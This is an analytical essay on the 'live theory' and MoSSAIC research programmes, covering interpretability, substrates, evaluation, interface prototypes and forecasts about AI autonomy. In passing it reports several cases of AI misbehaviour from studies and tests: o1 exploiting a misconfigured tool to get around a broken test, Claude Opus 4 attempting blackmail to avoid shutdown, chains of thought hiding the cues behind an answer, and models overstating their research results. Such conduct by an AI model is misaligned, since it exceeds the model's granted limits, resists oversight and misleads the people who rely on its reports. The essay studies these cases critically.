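### The defence of mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network which handles new data well has learned some of the structure in its training data, so there is something inside it to explain. They consider an explanation faithful if, on a given range of data, its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer, not just its final outputs.

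Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 59. Some networks learned the "Clock" method, which places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. The score for a candidate answer c is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a multiple of 2π/59, and is highest when c is correct. Networks with constant attention learned the "Pizza" method, which takes the midpoint of the two positions and checks which slice of the disc contains it. Its score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

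Both methods give the right answer every time, but they compute it differently. With w = 2π/59, the extra Pizza factor is 1 when a and b are equal and about 0.03 when they are 29 apart, so a Pizza network needs other values of w to get those sums right. A Clock explanation would predict a Pizza network's answers perfectly but be wrong about how the network computed them. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the explanation would be behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful.

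Their definition applies to one model and one range of data, so the Clock explanation of one network isn't refuted when someone trains another network that uses Pizza. But a safety case usually needs a claim about untested situations, which the definition alone doesn't supply.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept several of the limits that MoSSAIC describes. They write that "though models may think, only systems behave," and that a feature inside a model might only point to a process elsewhere in the system. Studying each agent in a group might not explain the group, just as studying traders one at a time might not explain a market. They also say that the best explanation depends on what its user already understands and wants to do with it. They see room for a new field that studies whole systems, whereas Farr and colleagues propose a new way of making theories.

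Mechanistic interpretability also depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, this is the conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of the systems being studied. They offer no argument that it is true and say that interpretability would face insurmountable obstacles if it were false. Live theory depends on the conjecture too, because a practitioner can't judge a formalism built on concepts that no human can grasp.

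### Is "substrate" precise enough to predict anything?

The early MoSSAIC papers define a substrate loosely, as the programmable environment in which a system runs. The definition draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a machine computes from the method it uses and from the physical parts that carry it out. A cash register, for example, computes sums by working in base 10 with gears. Farr and colleagues use "substrate" for both the method and the physical parts.

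In one of the team's 2026 posts, Vardhan then formally defines a substrate as having four components. A bank transfer illustrates them, in which Alice can send Bob €500 through a website, by phone or by cheque.

1. The language is the set of instructions the system accepts, such as web forms or spoken words.
2. The meaning map takes each instruction to an abstract behaviour, here a change in two balances.
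3. The resource profile covers limits such as time, memory and numerical precision.
4. The observable interface determines which parts of the behaviour an observer can see.

A fraud detector that monitors only the website will miss the same fraud committed by phone. Likewise, a safety test based on answers to a fixed set of questions has one interface, and a researcher who examines activations has another. This part of the definition is useful because it requires people to say what they observed before claiming that two systems behave alike.

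The definition is much less useful for prediction. The same post measures the similarity of two substrates by how much the sets of behaviours they can produce overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. The result depends almost entirely on what the user decides beforehand to count as behaviour. The Clock and Pizza networks have a similarity of 1 if behaviour means the final answer and 0 if it means the scores behind the answer. Under the second choice, two copies of a network whose scores differed only in the sixth decimal place would also have a similarity of 0.

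The definition also doesn't indicate which changes of substrate will matter. The four components don't imply that an 8-bit format would resist an attack better than both a 16-bit and a 4-bit one, so Zahran and colleagues had to find this out by experiment.

The posts contradict each other about the sorting example. The first repeats the MoSSAIC papers' claim that mergesort reads scattered memory, while the third says that mergesort reads memory in order and that quicksort has more cache misses on large inputs. If people can use "substrate" to explain either result, the term doesn't yet explain either one, and it is more useful as a checklist of things to record.

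Groundless says that "[m]ost meaningful concepts" resist "single formulaic models", yet it has written a formal definition of its own central concept. This is consistent with live theory, which allows formalisms and objects only to depending on one. But the definition's four components are slots, which the posts fill in turn with a Python interpreter, a graphics processor and a language model. That is generalization by variable and substitution, the procedure Sahil wants an alternative to. The group seems to have needed it for the usual reason, which is that people can't compare two deployments without a shared description of both.

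### Sahil on reading model behaviour

Sahil's own comments on AI systems are mostly about evaluation, with a warning against using words for human minds as if they meant the same thing in a machine. Several are about o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024 and trained to write out a long "chain of thought" before answering. According to Sahil, that term leads people to expect reasoning that moves forward to a conclusion. But training a model to make its chain agree with its answer can also work backwards, so that the chain becomes a rationalization for a bad answer. Sahil admits that people rationalize too, but someone who treats the chain as thought risks underestimating the system's ability to deceive.

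*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) later provided evidence for part of this. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models acknowledged using them. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A chain of thought can therefore leave out a cause of the answer, but one that mentions a bad reason still gives an evaluator something to investigate.

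Sahil also warns against reading too much menace into a model's behaviour. In one of OpenAI's security tests, o1 had to break into a target that failed to start because of a fault in the test setup. The model found a misconfigured management tool on the same network and used it to get the answer. Commenters took this as a sign that o1 seeks power. In the thread *why is o1 so deceptive*, Sahil replied that the challenge was explicitly about exploiting vulnerabilities, so the prompt may have cued the behaviour. If it did, the behaviour would not be evidence that the model seeks power independently.

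Suppose a model with such a drive would do this in a hacking challenge 60% of the time, and a model without one would do it 50% of the time. If we initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had the drive, seeing this once should raise our estimate to only about 12%. If the model instead did the same thing while tidying a spreadsheet, and the rates there were 10% and 1%, our estimate should rise from 10% to about 53%.

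A commenter on *gpt o1* made a similar argument about another safety test of the model, by Apollo Research. The "developers" o1 deceived were characters in a role-play, and they lacked the real developers' control over the model.

Sahil's argument is good, but it answers a narrower question than the one OpenAI raised. OpenAI described the incident as showing elements of power-seeking because the model gathered extra resources when its assigned goal proved impossible. This is worrying even if the model has no independent drive, because a system that exceeds its intended limits whenever a task calls for it can do harm on behalf of an ordinary user. Whether the model has such a drive still matters for control, as Sahil notes, because people would have more chances to stop a system that needs human participation to behave this way.

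The dispute over David Chalmers's "quasi-beliefs" concerns the same habit of description. A system quasi-believes something if people can usefully interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) explains that this definition is purely a stipulation, which applies an existing theory of belief without asserting that the system has real beliefs.

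Sahil objects that the definition still depends on "behaviour", which people learned to interpret by watching humans and animals. The prefix "quasi-" also suggests that the description is roughly right everywhere, when it may be exactly right in one setting and absurd in another. Sahil compares this to calling rationalization "quasi-rationality". Rationalization imitates reasoning, so treating it as a slightly weaker form of reasoning is misleading. One commenter answered that "behaviour" can mean the text a model produced, which needs no comparison with animals. Chalmers allows that a model may lack quasi-beliefs where it is inconsistent, but thinks it is consistent enough elsewhere for the word to be useful.

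Sahil's alternative, a separate label for each context, could help settle this by experiment. For a coding agent that "believes" a file is in a certain folder, one label could cover what the agent answers when asked, another where it looks when it needs the file, and a third what it does after someone moves the file. Evaluators could then measure how often the agent's behavior in one context predicts its behavior in another. If its answers predicted its actions 98% of the time across many tasks, the single word "believes" would be justified for those tasks. If the figure fell to 60% in long sessions, evaluators would know to stop using the word there.

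### What an evaluator would do differently

The 2026 posts directly support one change, which is that evaluators should report what the test could observe as well as the deployment it tested. The other changes are inferences from the arguments of Farr and Sahil. Evaluators would record the numerical format, tools, memory and hardware, and repeat at least some tests when a developer changes any of these. If a result was alarming, they would look for the same behaviour in a task that doesn't encourage it. They would also follow up a reassuring probe result by checking whether the relevant information could be outside the network.

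Evaluators still need general knowledge about what carries over between contexts, because testing each one separately takes many trials. If a model never fails in 300 independent trials, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in that setting is below 1%. With four numerical formats, five sets of tools and three kinds of chip, there are 60 settings, and the same assurance for each takes 18,000 trials. Evaluators can run fewer only if they have reason to think that some settings behave alike, so they can't treat every context as unique.

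### How well alignment training generalizes

Training has the same problem, because developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that some alignment training carries over surprisingly far beyond the situations it covers. After they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put them into fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on stories about well-behaved AI also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

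Training directly on cases like those in the test also raised the test score, but it did not improve results on separate audits. An evaluator who had only the test would have rated that training a success. This strongly supports keeping some evaluations unlike anything in the training data.

The results are partly encouraging for live theory. Training on explanations and examples of good judgement generalised better than practice on similar cases, which fits Sahil's view that people can convey the point of an idea without reducing it to a template. But Anthropic used ordinary training and one shared set of documents. No AI wrote a new formalism for each setting, so the experiment supports using informal reasons but doesn't test the rendering step.

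That success is not typical. Jack Lindsey writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits Farr's complaint about prosaic alignment better than the earlier experiment does. The two findings are compatible because the experiment describes methods that worked, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. But both concern new situations for the same family of models, so neither shows whether good behaviour would survive a change of architecture.

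## Tools for AI-assisted theorizing and the forecast behind them

So far, Sahil's group has mostly built software for talking, reading and sharing notes. Sahil thought live theory was too ambitious to start with, and wanted people to practise the same way of designing on ordinary interfaces first.

Word processors offer bold, italics and underlining. Someone who invents an "overline" style can't paste it into a friend's document, because the friend's program has no such style. Sahil would have AI translate between the two programs, perhaps by showing the friend an underline. Live theory would have AI translate definitions in a similar way. Interfaces are also good practice for live theory because users notice within minutes when one is annoying.

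In *What, if not agency?*, Demski describes the target of alignment as "a particular relationship between humans and AI", which nobody can engineer from a distance. On this view, how people use AI every day is part of the alignment problem. This explains why a safety project spends so much time on software design, although it is a stretch to call a better notes app safety work.

### Lazy and live design

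Sahil calls a design "lazy" if it adds AI to an old tool without changing the tool's structure. The usual example is a chatbot, and Sahil jokingly told workshop applicants that building one would get them disqualified. A "live" design does without structure that exists only because personal attention used to be impractical. Waiting for a future AI to do everything also counts as lazy, because it leaves nothing to design.

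Suppose two colleagues want to publish a recorded conversation that includes some family news. Ordinarily they would pause the recording or edit it later. The lazy way to use AI is to have it write one summary for everybody and delete whatever looks private. In the live approach, a speaker says "privacy here" and keeps talking, and AI later uses that hint to make a version for each reader that changes the private details but keeps the point.

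Sahil's example of building regulations is less convincing. The lazy design is a chatbot that answers questions about the building code. In the live design, regulators set an objective, such as 90% of new houses withstanding a once-in-a-century disaster, and AI tells each builder whether a plan is good enough for the area. But the 90% applies to new houses as a group, so the plan for one house can't show whether that house is allowed to be among the 10% that fail. Somebody still has to turn the objective into a standard for individual houses, and neighbours who get different answers will want to read that standard.

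### Opportunity modeling

Safety researchers often work from a threat model, a description of what could go wrong and how. Sahil wants an equivalent for what AI could make possible, and calls it opportunity modeling. Sahil compares today's forecasters to people who knew only the telegraph. Those people could predict cheaper and faster messages, but hardly any imagined jobs that depend on video calls. Sahil also finds it suspect when a new safety organisation plans around a ten-year timeline without asking how AI will change the organisation's research methods in three to five years.

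The method places each idea on a chart. The horizontal axis, adaptivity, shows how capable the AI must be for the idea to work. The vertical axis, adoption, shows how many people have to take part. A tool someone builds for their own notes goes near the bottom. A calendar system that lets every community keep its own week goes near the top, because it is useless until other people's calendars can handle it. The chart continues below zero for opportunities to reject a technology, which may come only once the technology has become alarming.

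Sahil is most interested in ideas that need moderately capable AI and very wide adoption. Nobody can predict the next machine-learning method, but people can influence how they adopt the AI they already have. A small group can't easily test such ideas, because a prototype's success or failure with a few dozen users is weak evidence of what would happen with very wide adoption.

### The design recipe

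Sahil also wrote a recipe for finding live designs, with messaging apps as the example.

1. Find a fixed structure that seems necessary. In a messaging app, each channel fixes who receives a message.
2. Imagine a clever person with hours to spend on each decision. They could read the message, get to know the sender's friends and work out who would benefit from it.
3. Suppose this person needed only milliseconds and everyone trusted them. People could then write notes without choosing recipients.
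4. Ask what hints the person would need. Senders and receivers might say what sort of content they want to send or see at the moment.
5. Build something similar with today's technology. The sender keeps a list of contacts with descriptions and marks a message "friends who are into jiu jitsu". AI matches it to people who have asked for "stuff about martial arts".

Sahil calls the result "autosubscription". The recipe is good at exposing structure that people have stopped noticing, but most of the difficulty is in meeting the third step's requirement of being "trusted". Suppose a sender has 200 contacts, 10 of whom should get a message, and the AI judges each contact correctly 98% of the time. About 14 people will receive the message, and about 4 of them shouldn't. Those mistakes hardly matter if the message is about jiu jitsu, but they would matter a great deal if it were about a medical diagnosis.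 The sender could check the list before sending, but that is roughly what people already do when they choose a channel.

### Workshops, prototypes and money

After two trial hackathons, one online and one in person, the group held a six-day workshop in November 2024 at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, which houses people working on effective altruism projects. Sahil, in *[AI Safety Workshop @ EA Hotel] Autostructures*, asked for $17,815 and raised $8,555, while CEEALAR, the charity behind the hotel, offered to pay for the venue and food. The workshop was meant, among other things, to test some of the hypotheses behind live theory and build tools that researchers could use immediately. One risk listed in the application was that a participant might leave to found a company that made AI more capable without making it safer.

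The 2025 AI Safety Camp project was larger. Groundless counts about 20 people and eight interface prototypes in its first phase. In the second phase, according to AI Safety Camp, four teams worked on research tools based on causal loop diagrams, which use arrows to show how quantities affect each other. One team extracted causal structure from conversations, and another tried to combine models from different fields. A third worked on changes that depend on a diagram's subject, rather than mechanical ones such as reversing every arrow. The last team planned a wiki that would explain formal work differently to each reader and use readers' feedback to improve the original.

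Three tools continued into a fellowship after the camp. The best documented is Live Conversational Threads. Adiga explains in *Live Conversational Threads* that the tool follows a research conversation, marks potential insights and displays how the threads connect. A researcher can then have AI turn a marked insight into a formalism for a particular use, so someone in interpretability and someone in evaluation could each get their own formal version of a remark about deception. This is the closest the project has come to building the rendering step. Adiga describes the tool as an alpha version and expects its mathematics to improve. Adiga tried it at two retreats, one for alignment researchers in Ooty, India, and one run by the research programme PIBBSS.

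Jayson Amati's tool, called both Vibe Decoding and Live Discernment, is meant to help a researcher notice when AI-written material is only superficially relevant. It would show which evidence and inferences bear on a question. Adiga relies on it to judge whether a generated formalism suits the situation, which Live Conversational Threads doesn't do. That arguably makes it the more important of the two tools, since AI can already produce formalisms faster than anyone can read them.

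The third tool is a platform for soloware, software that someone makes for their own use with AI's help. Demski's example is Ben Vallack, a video-maker who used AI-assisted coding to replace Apple's photo software. On the platform, which Aayush Kucheria and Kuil Schoneveld built, people would share ways of viewing a text. A researcher who liked how a colleague laid out a paper's argument could have an AI agent borrow the idea, and the colleague would get credit.

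The published accounts of these tools don't compare them with ordinary methods. Adiga thanks the people who tried Live Conversational Threads, but doesn't say whether they remembered more or had better ideas than they would have with a transcript and a summary. Demonstrations show that the tools run, which is a reasonable aim for a first prototype but much less than the workshop's original goal of validating hypotheses.

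Prasad sought $30,000 for a residency of three to four weeks, probably in India, to develop the tools further. The appeal raised $15,000, all from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI. Together, the two public appeals raised $23,555 of the $47,815 sought. Groundless also thanks the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and GoodForever, but does not give amounts.

For the 2026 camp, Groundless (2025) advertised three projects. Autostructures would continue the interface work, and MoSSAIC would study the limits of interpretability. The third, AI 2037, would test the forecast on which the other work depends, that AI will go on struggling to have "integrity". Its volunteers were to collect evidence for and against this forecast and make specific bets on it. One fellow, Kucheria, describes moving from a fellowship to a full-time role over a year and a half, and led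 a team at the 2026 camp.

### Why Sahil expects a middle period

Sahil's plan assumes a middle period in which AI is cheap, fast and everywhere but only moderately creative and not dangerously autonomous. Schoneveld and Sahil treat efficiency, intelligence and autonomy as separate scales, and expect efficiency to improve most easily and autonomy least easily. They use "autonomy" to mean something like self-motivation, so an agent that works alone for hours can still rank low on that scale. Demski writes that the period could last months, years or decades.

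*Scaling what used not to scale* offers a reason to expect AI's creativity to be limited. Living things look after themselves at every level, from fighting off germs to making friends, and this stake in the world may be what lets people form ideas that fit it. AI has no such stake, and a robot body full of sensors would not give it one.

Sahil's argument about autonomy starts from a similar thought. Demski reconstructs it as a reply to the common claim that a computer could have a person's kind of agency because it could simulate a person. Sahil answers that the simulation would break the connection between the person's concerns and the things those concerns are about. For example, a person cares about staying at a safe body temperature. Their simulated copy would care about the temperature of a simulated body, but its survival would depend on the temperature of a processor that it had never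 felt.

Sahil therefore expects AI to be careless about its own hardware for some time, even when it is very capable in other ways. Demski compares such a system to a person who can't feel pain. It might know what it should do to protect itself and still not really try. Making an AI care about its hardware would take a long process of mutual adjustment, much as players in a game have to learn an equilibrium by playing. The same difficulty makes alignment hard, because people also need AI to join the networks through which they look after each other.

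Sahil has outlined a longer version in the abstract of a planned essay, arguing that an AI will ignore whatever it doesn't treat as relevant and will have no motive to expand its interests. Adding a program that makes a capable model act like an agent would then leave gaps in what the whole system notices, which people could use to shut it down. Sahil doesn't find this wholly reassuring, and also predicts new dangers resembling s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) from AI that is only partly aligned.

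### Doubts about late autonomy

Demski says this may be the part of Sahil's thinking that most deserves scepticism. Demski argues that it would take only a little work to redirect the simulated person's concerns, perhaps by telling them that they are in a simulation. The two have debated this in a recorded talk, "Sim-o-phone". According to Groundless, Sahil replied that the message might reach the person without sinking in, because people are easily absorbed in the world they already inhabit. Demski remained unconvinced.

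The comparison with pain may not help Sahil either. Demski points out that people who can't feel pain may get hurt because they don't know something is wrong, not because they don't care. If so, the remedy for an AI is information about its condition, and data centres already monitor processor temperatures. One commenter on Demski's explainer went further and proposed training an AI on objectives that make its temperature and battery level matter to it.

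A more basic problem is that an AI can resist being switched off without caring about its hardware. It only needs a goal that it can't achieve once it is off. Lawfare describes simulated tests in which AI models worked as email agents for a company and had a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing. When Claude Opus 4 learned that it would be shut down and replaced by a system with different goals, it tried blackmail. Sahil accepts that models sometimes resist shutdown, and predicts only that they won't automatically become good at it as their other abilities improve. The tests don't refute that prediction, but they show that an AI can have a motive for resisting shutdown other than concern for a body.

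Another commenter had a simpler explanation for why language models usually let people shut them down. The models pursue aims over very short spans, and an AI has reason to avoid shutdown only if it has at least one goal about long-run outcomes. If short horizons are the reason, resistance should become more competent as developers train models on longer tasks, whether or not the models ever care about a processor. The commenter expected that change within a decade, whereas Sahil would expect the resistance to remain half-hearted.

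### Market pressure and accountability

Even if AI could remain a tool, people may not want it to. Demski describes Sahil's ideal as "co-agency", in which AI works like an exosuit that makes its wearer stronger, rather than like a robot that does the job for them. A commenter who liked this vision doubted it would last as AI improved, and admitted to wanting AI to do many things for them. The commenter cited Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and better at learning. A second commenter thought people have far less control over the direction of technology than Sahil supposes, particularly when the alternative doesn't make AI more capable.

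These objections are strong because they hold even if nobody is careless or malicious. A laboratory could accept everything Sahil says about interfaces and still sell agents, because customers pay for finished work. Sahil's best reply is that design affects what customers learn to want, but that effect depends on wide adoption, which the project doesn't have.

A commenter raised a separate objection to soloware, arguing that if every program is custom-made, it becomes harder to trace how a program was created or who is responsible for the harm it does, and misuse becomes easier. A fault in a program with one user may also stay there until it hurts that user, whereas with a widely used app, one person can report a fault and everyone gets the repair. The sharing platform could help by recording where each borrowed piece came from, which it would need to do anyway to credit designers.

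### The forecast in late 2026

The prediction about cost has held up very well. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

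But this is the price of a fixed level of ability, and people keep moving to better models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would buy six million of those 0.04-cent answers. Rendering may therefore become very cheap where an older level of ability is good enough, but it will remain expensive for some time where it needs the best available AI.

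*Scaling what used not to scale* predicted that AI would be moderately creative, getting cheaper and more reliable without producing revolutionary results. That prediction has failed in mathematics, where AI has contributed to two results that are revolutionary by any ordinary standard. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In the same month a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

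Sahil could answer that people had already stated both problems exactly, while live theory is about finding the right concepts. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof, also wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that the proof builds on earlier human work without properly crediting it. These points are a fair defence of a narrower forecast. The argument from embodiment is still weaker, because AI has now produced a proof of this depth without any stake in the world, though mathematics may be the subject where such a stake matters least.

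Research on AI itself gives Sahil more support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a bad sign for any tool that gives a practitioner a formalism they can't check. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could invent one.

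Routine research is changing faster. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. This unevenness fits a middle period, but a success rate that doubles in seven months suggests the period may be short. If so, a tool that takes two years to get beyond an alpha version could arrive too late for the conditions it was designed for.

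The autonomy forecast is harder to assess. Agents now do long tasks alone, which many people would call autonomy, but Schoneveld and Sahil's definition requires the agent to be self-motivated. These agents therefore don't count against the forecast, but the definition also makes the forecast less useful for safety, since an agent can exceed its limits without any motive of its own, as o1 may have done in OpenAI's hacking test. Groundless predicts that hallucination is only the first of many AI "mental illnesses" that will undermine autonomous abilities, and that later ones will include an AI's inability to protect itself. It gives no date or threshold for judging that the prediction has failed.

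Neither Sahil nor Groundless appears to have published a revised forecast in 2026. The latest sign of activity is Groundless' *Interface Alignment Interventions*, which invites people to a contest that researchers and coaches associated with the group plan to hold in August. Each entrant would work with one user over about three sessions, notice where software pulled the user in or made them tune out, and design a small change to help. The contest is about companies, governments and AI making software predatory faster than people can make it useful for themselves. It would be worth running even if the middle period doesn't last.
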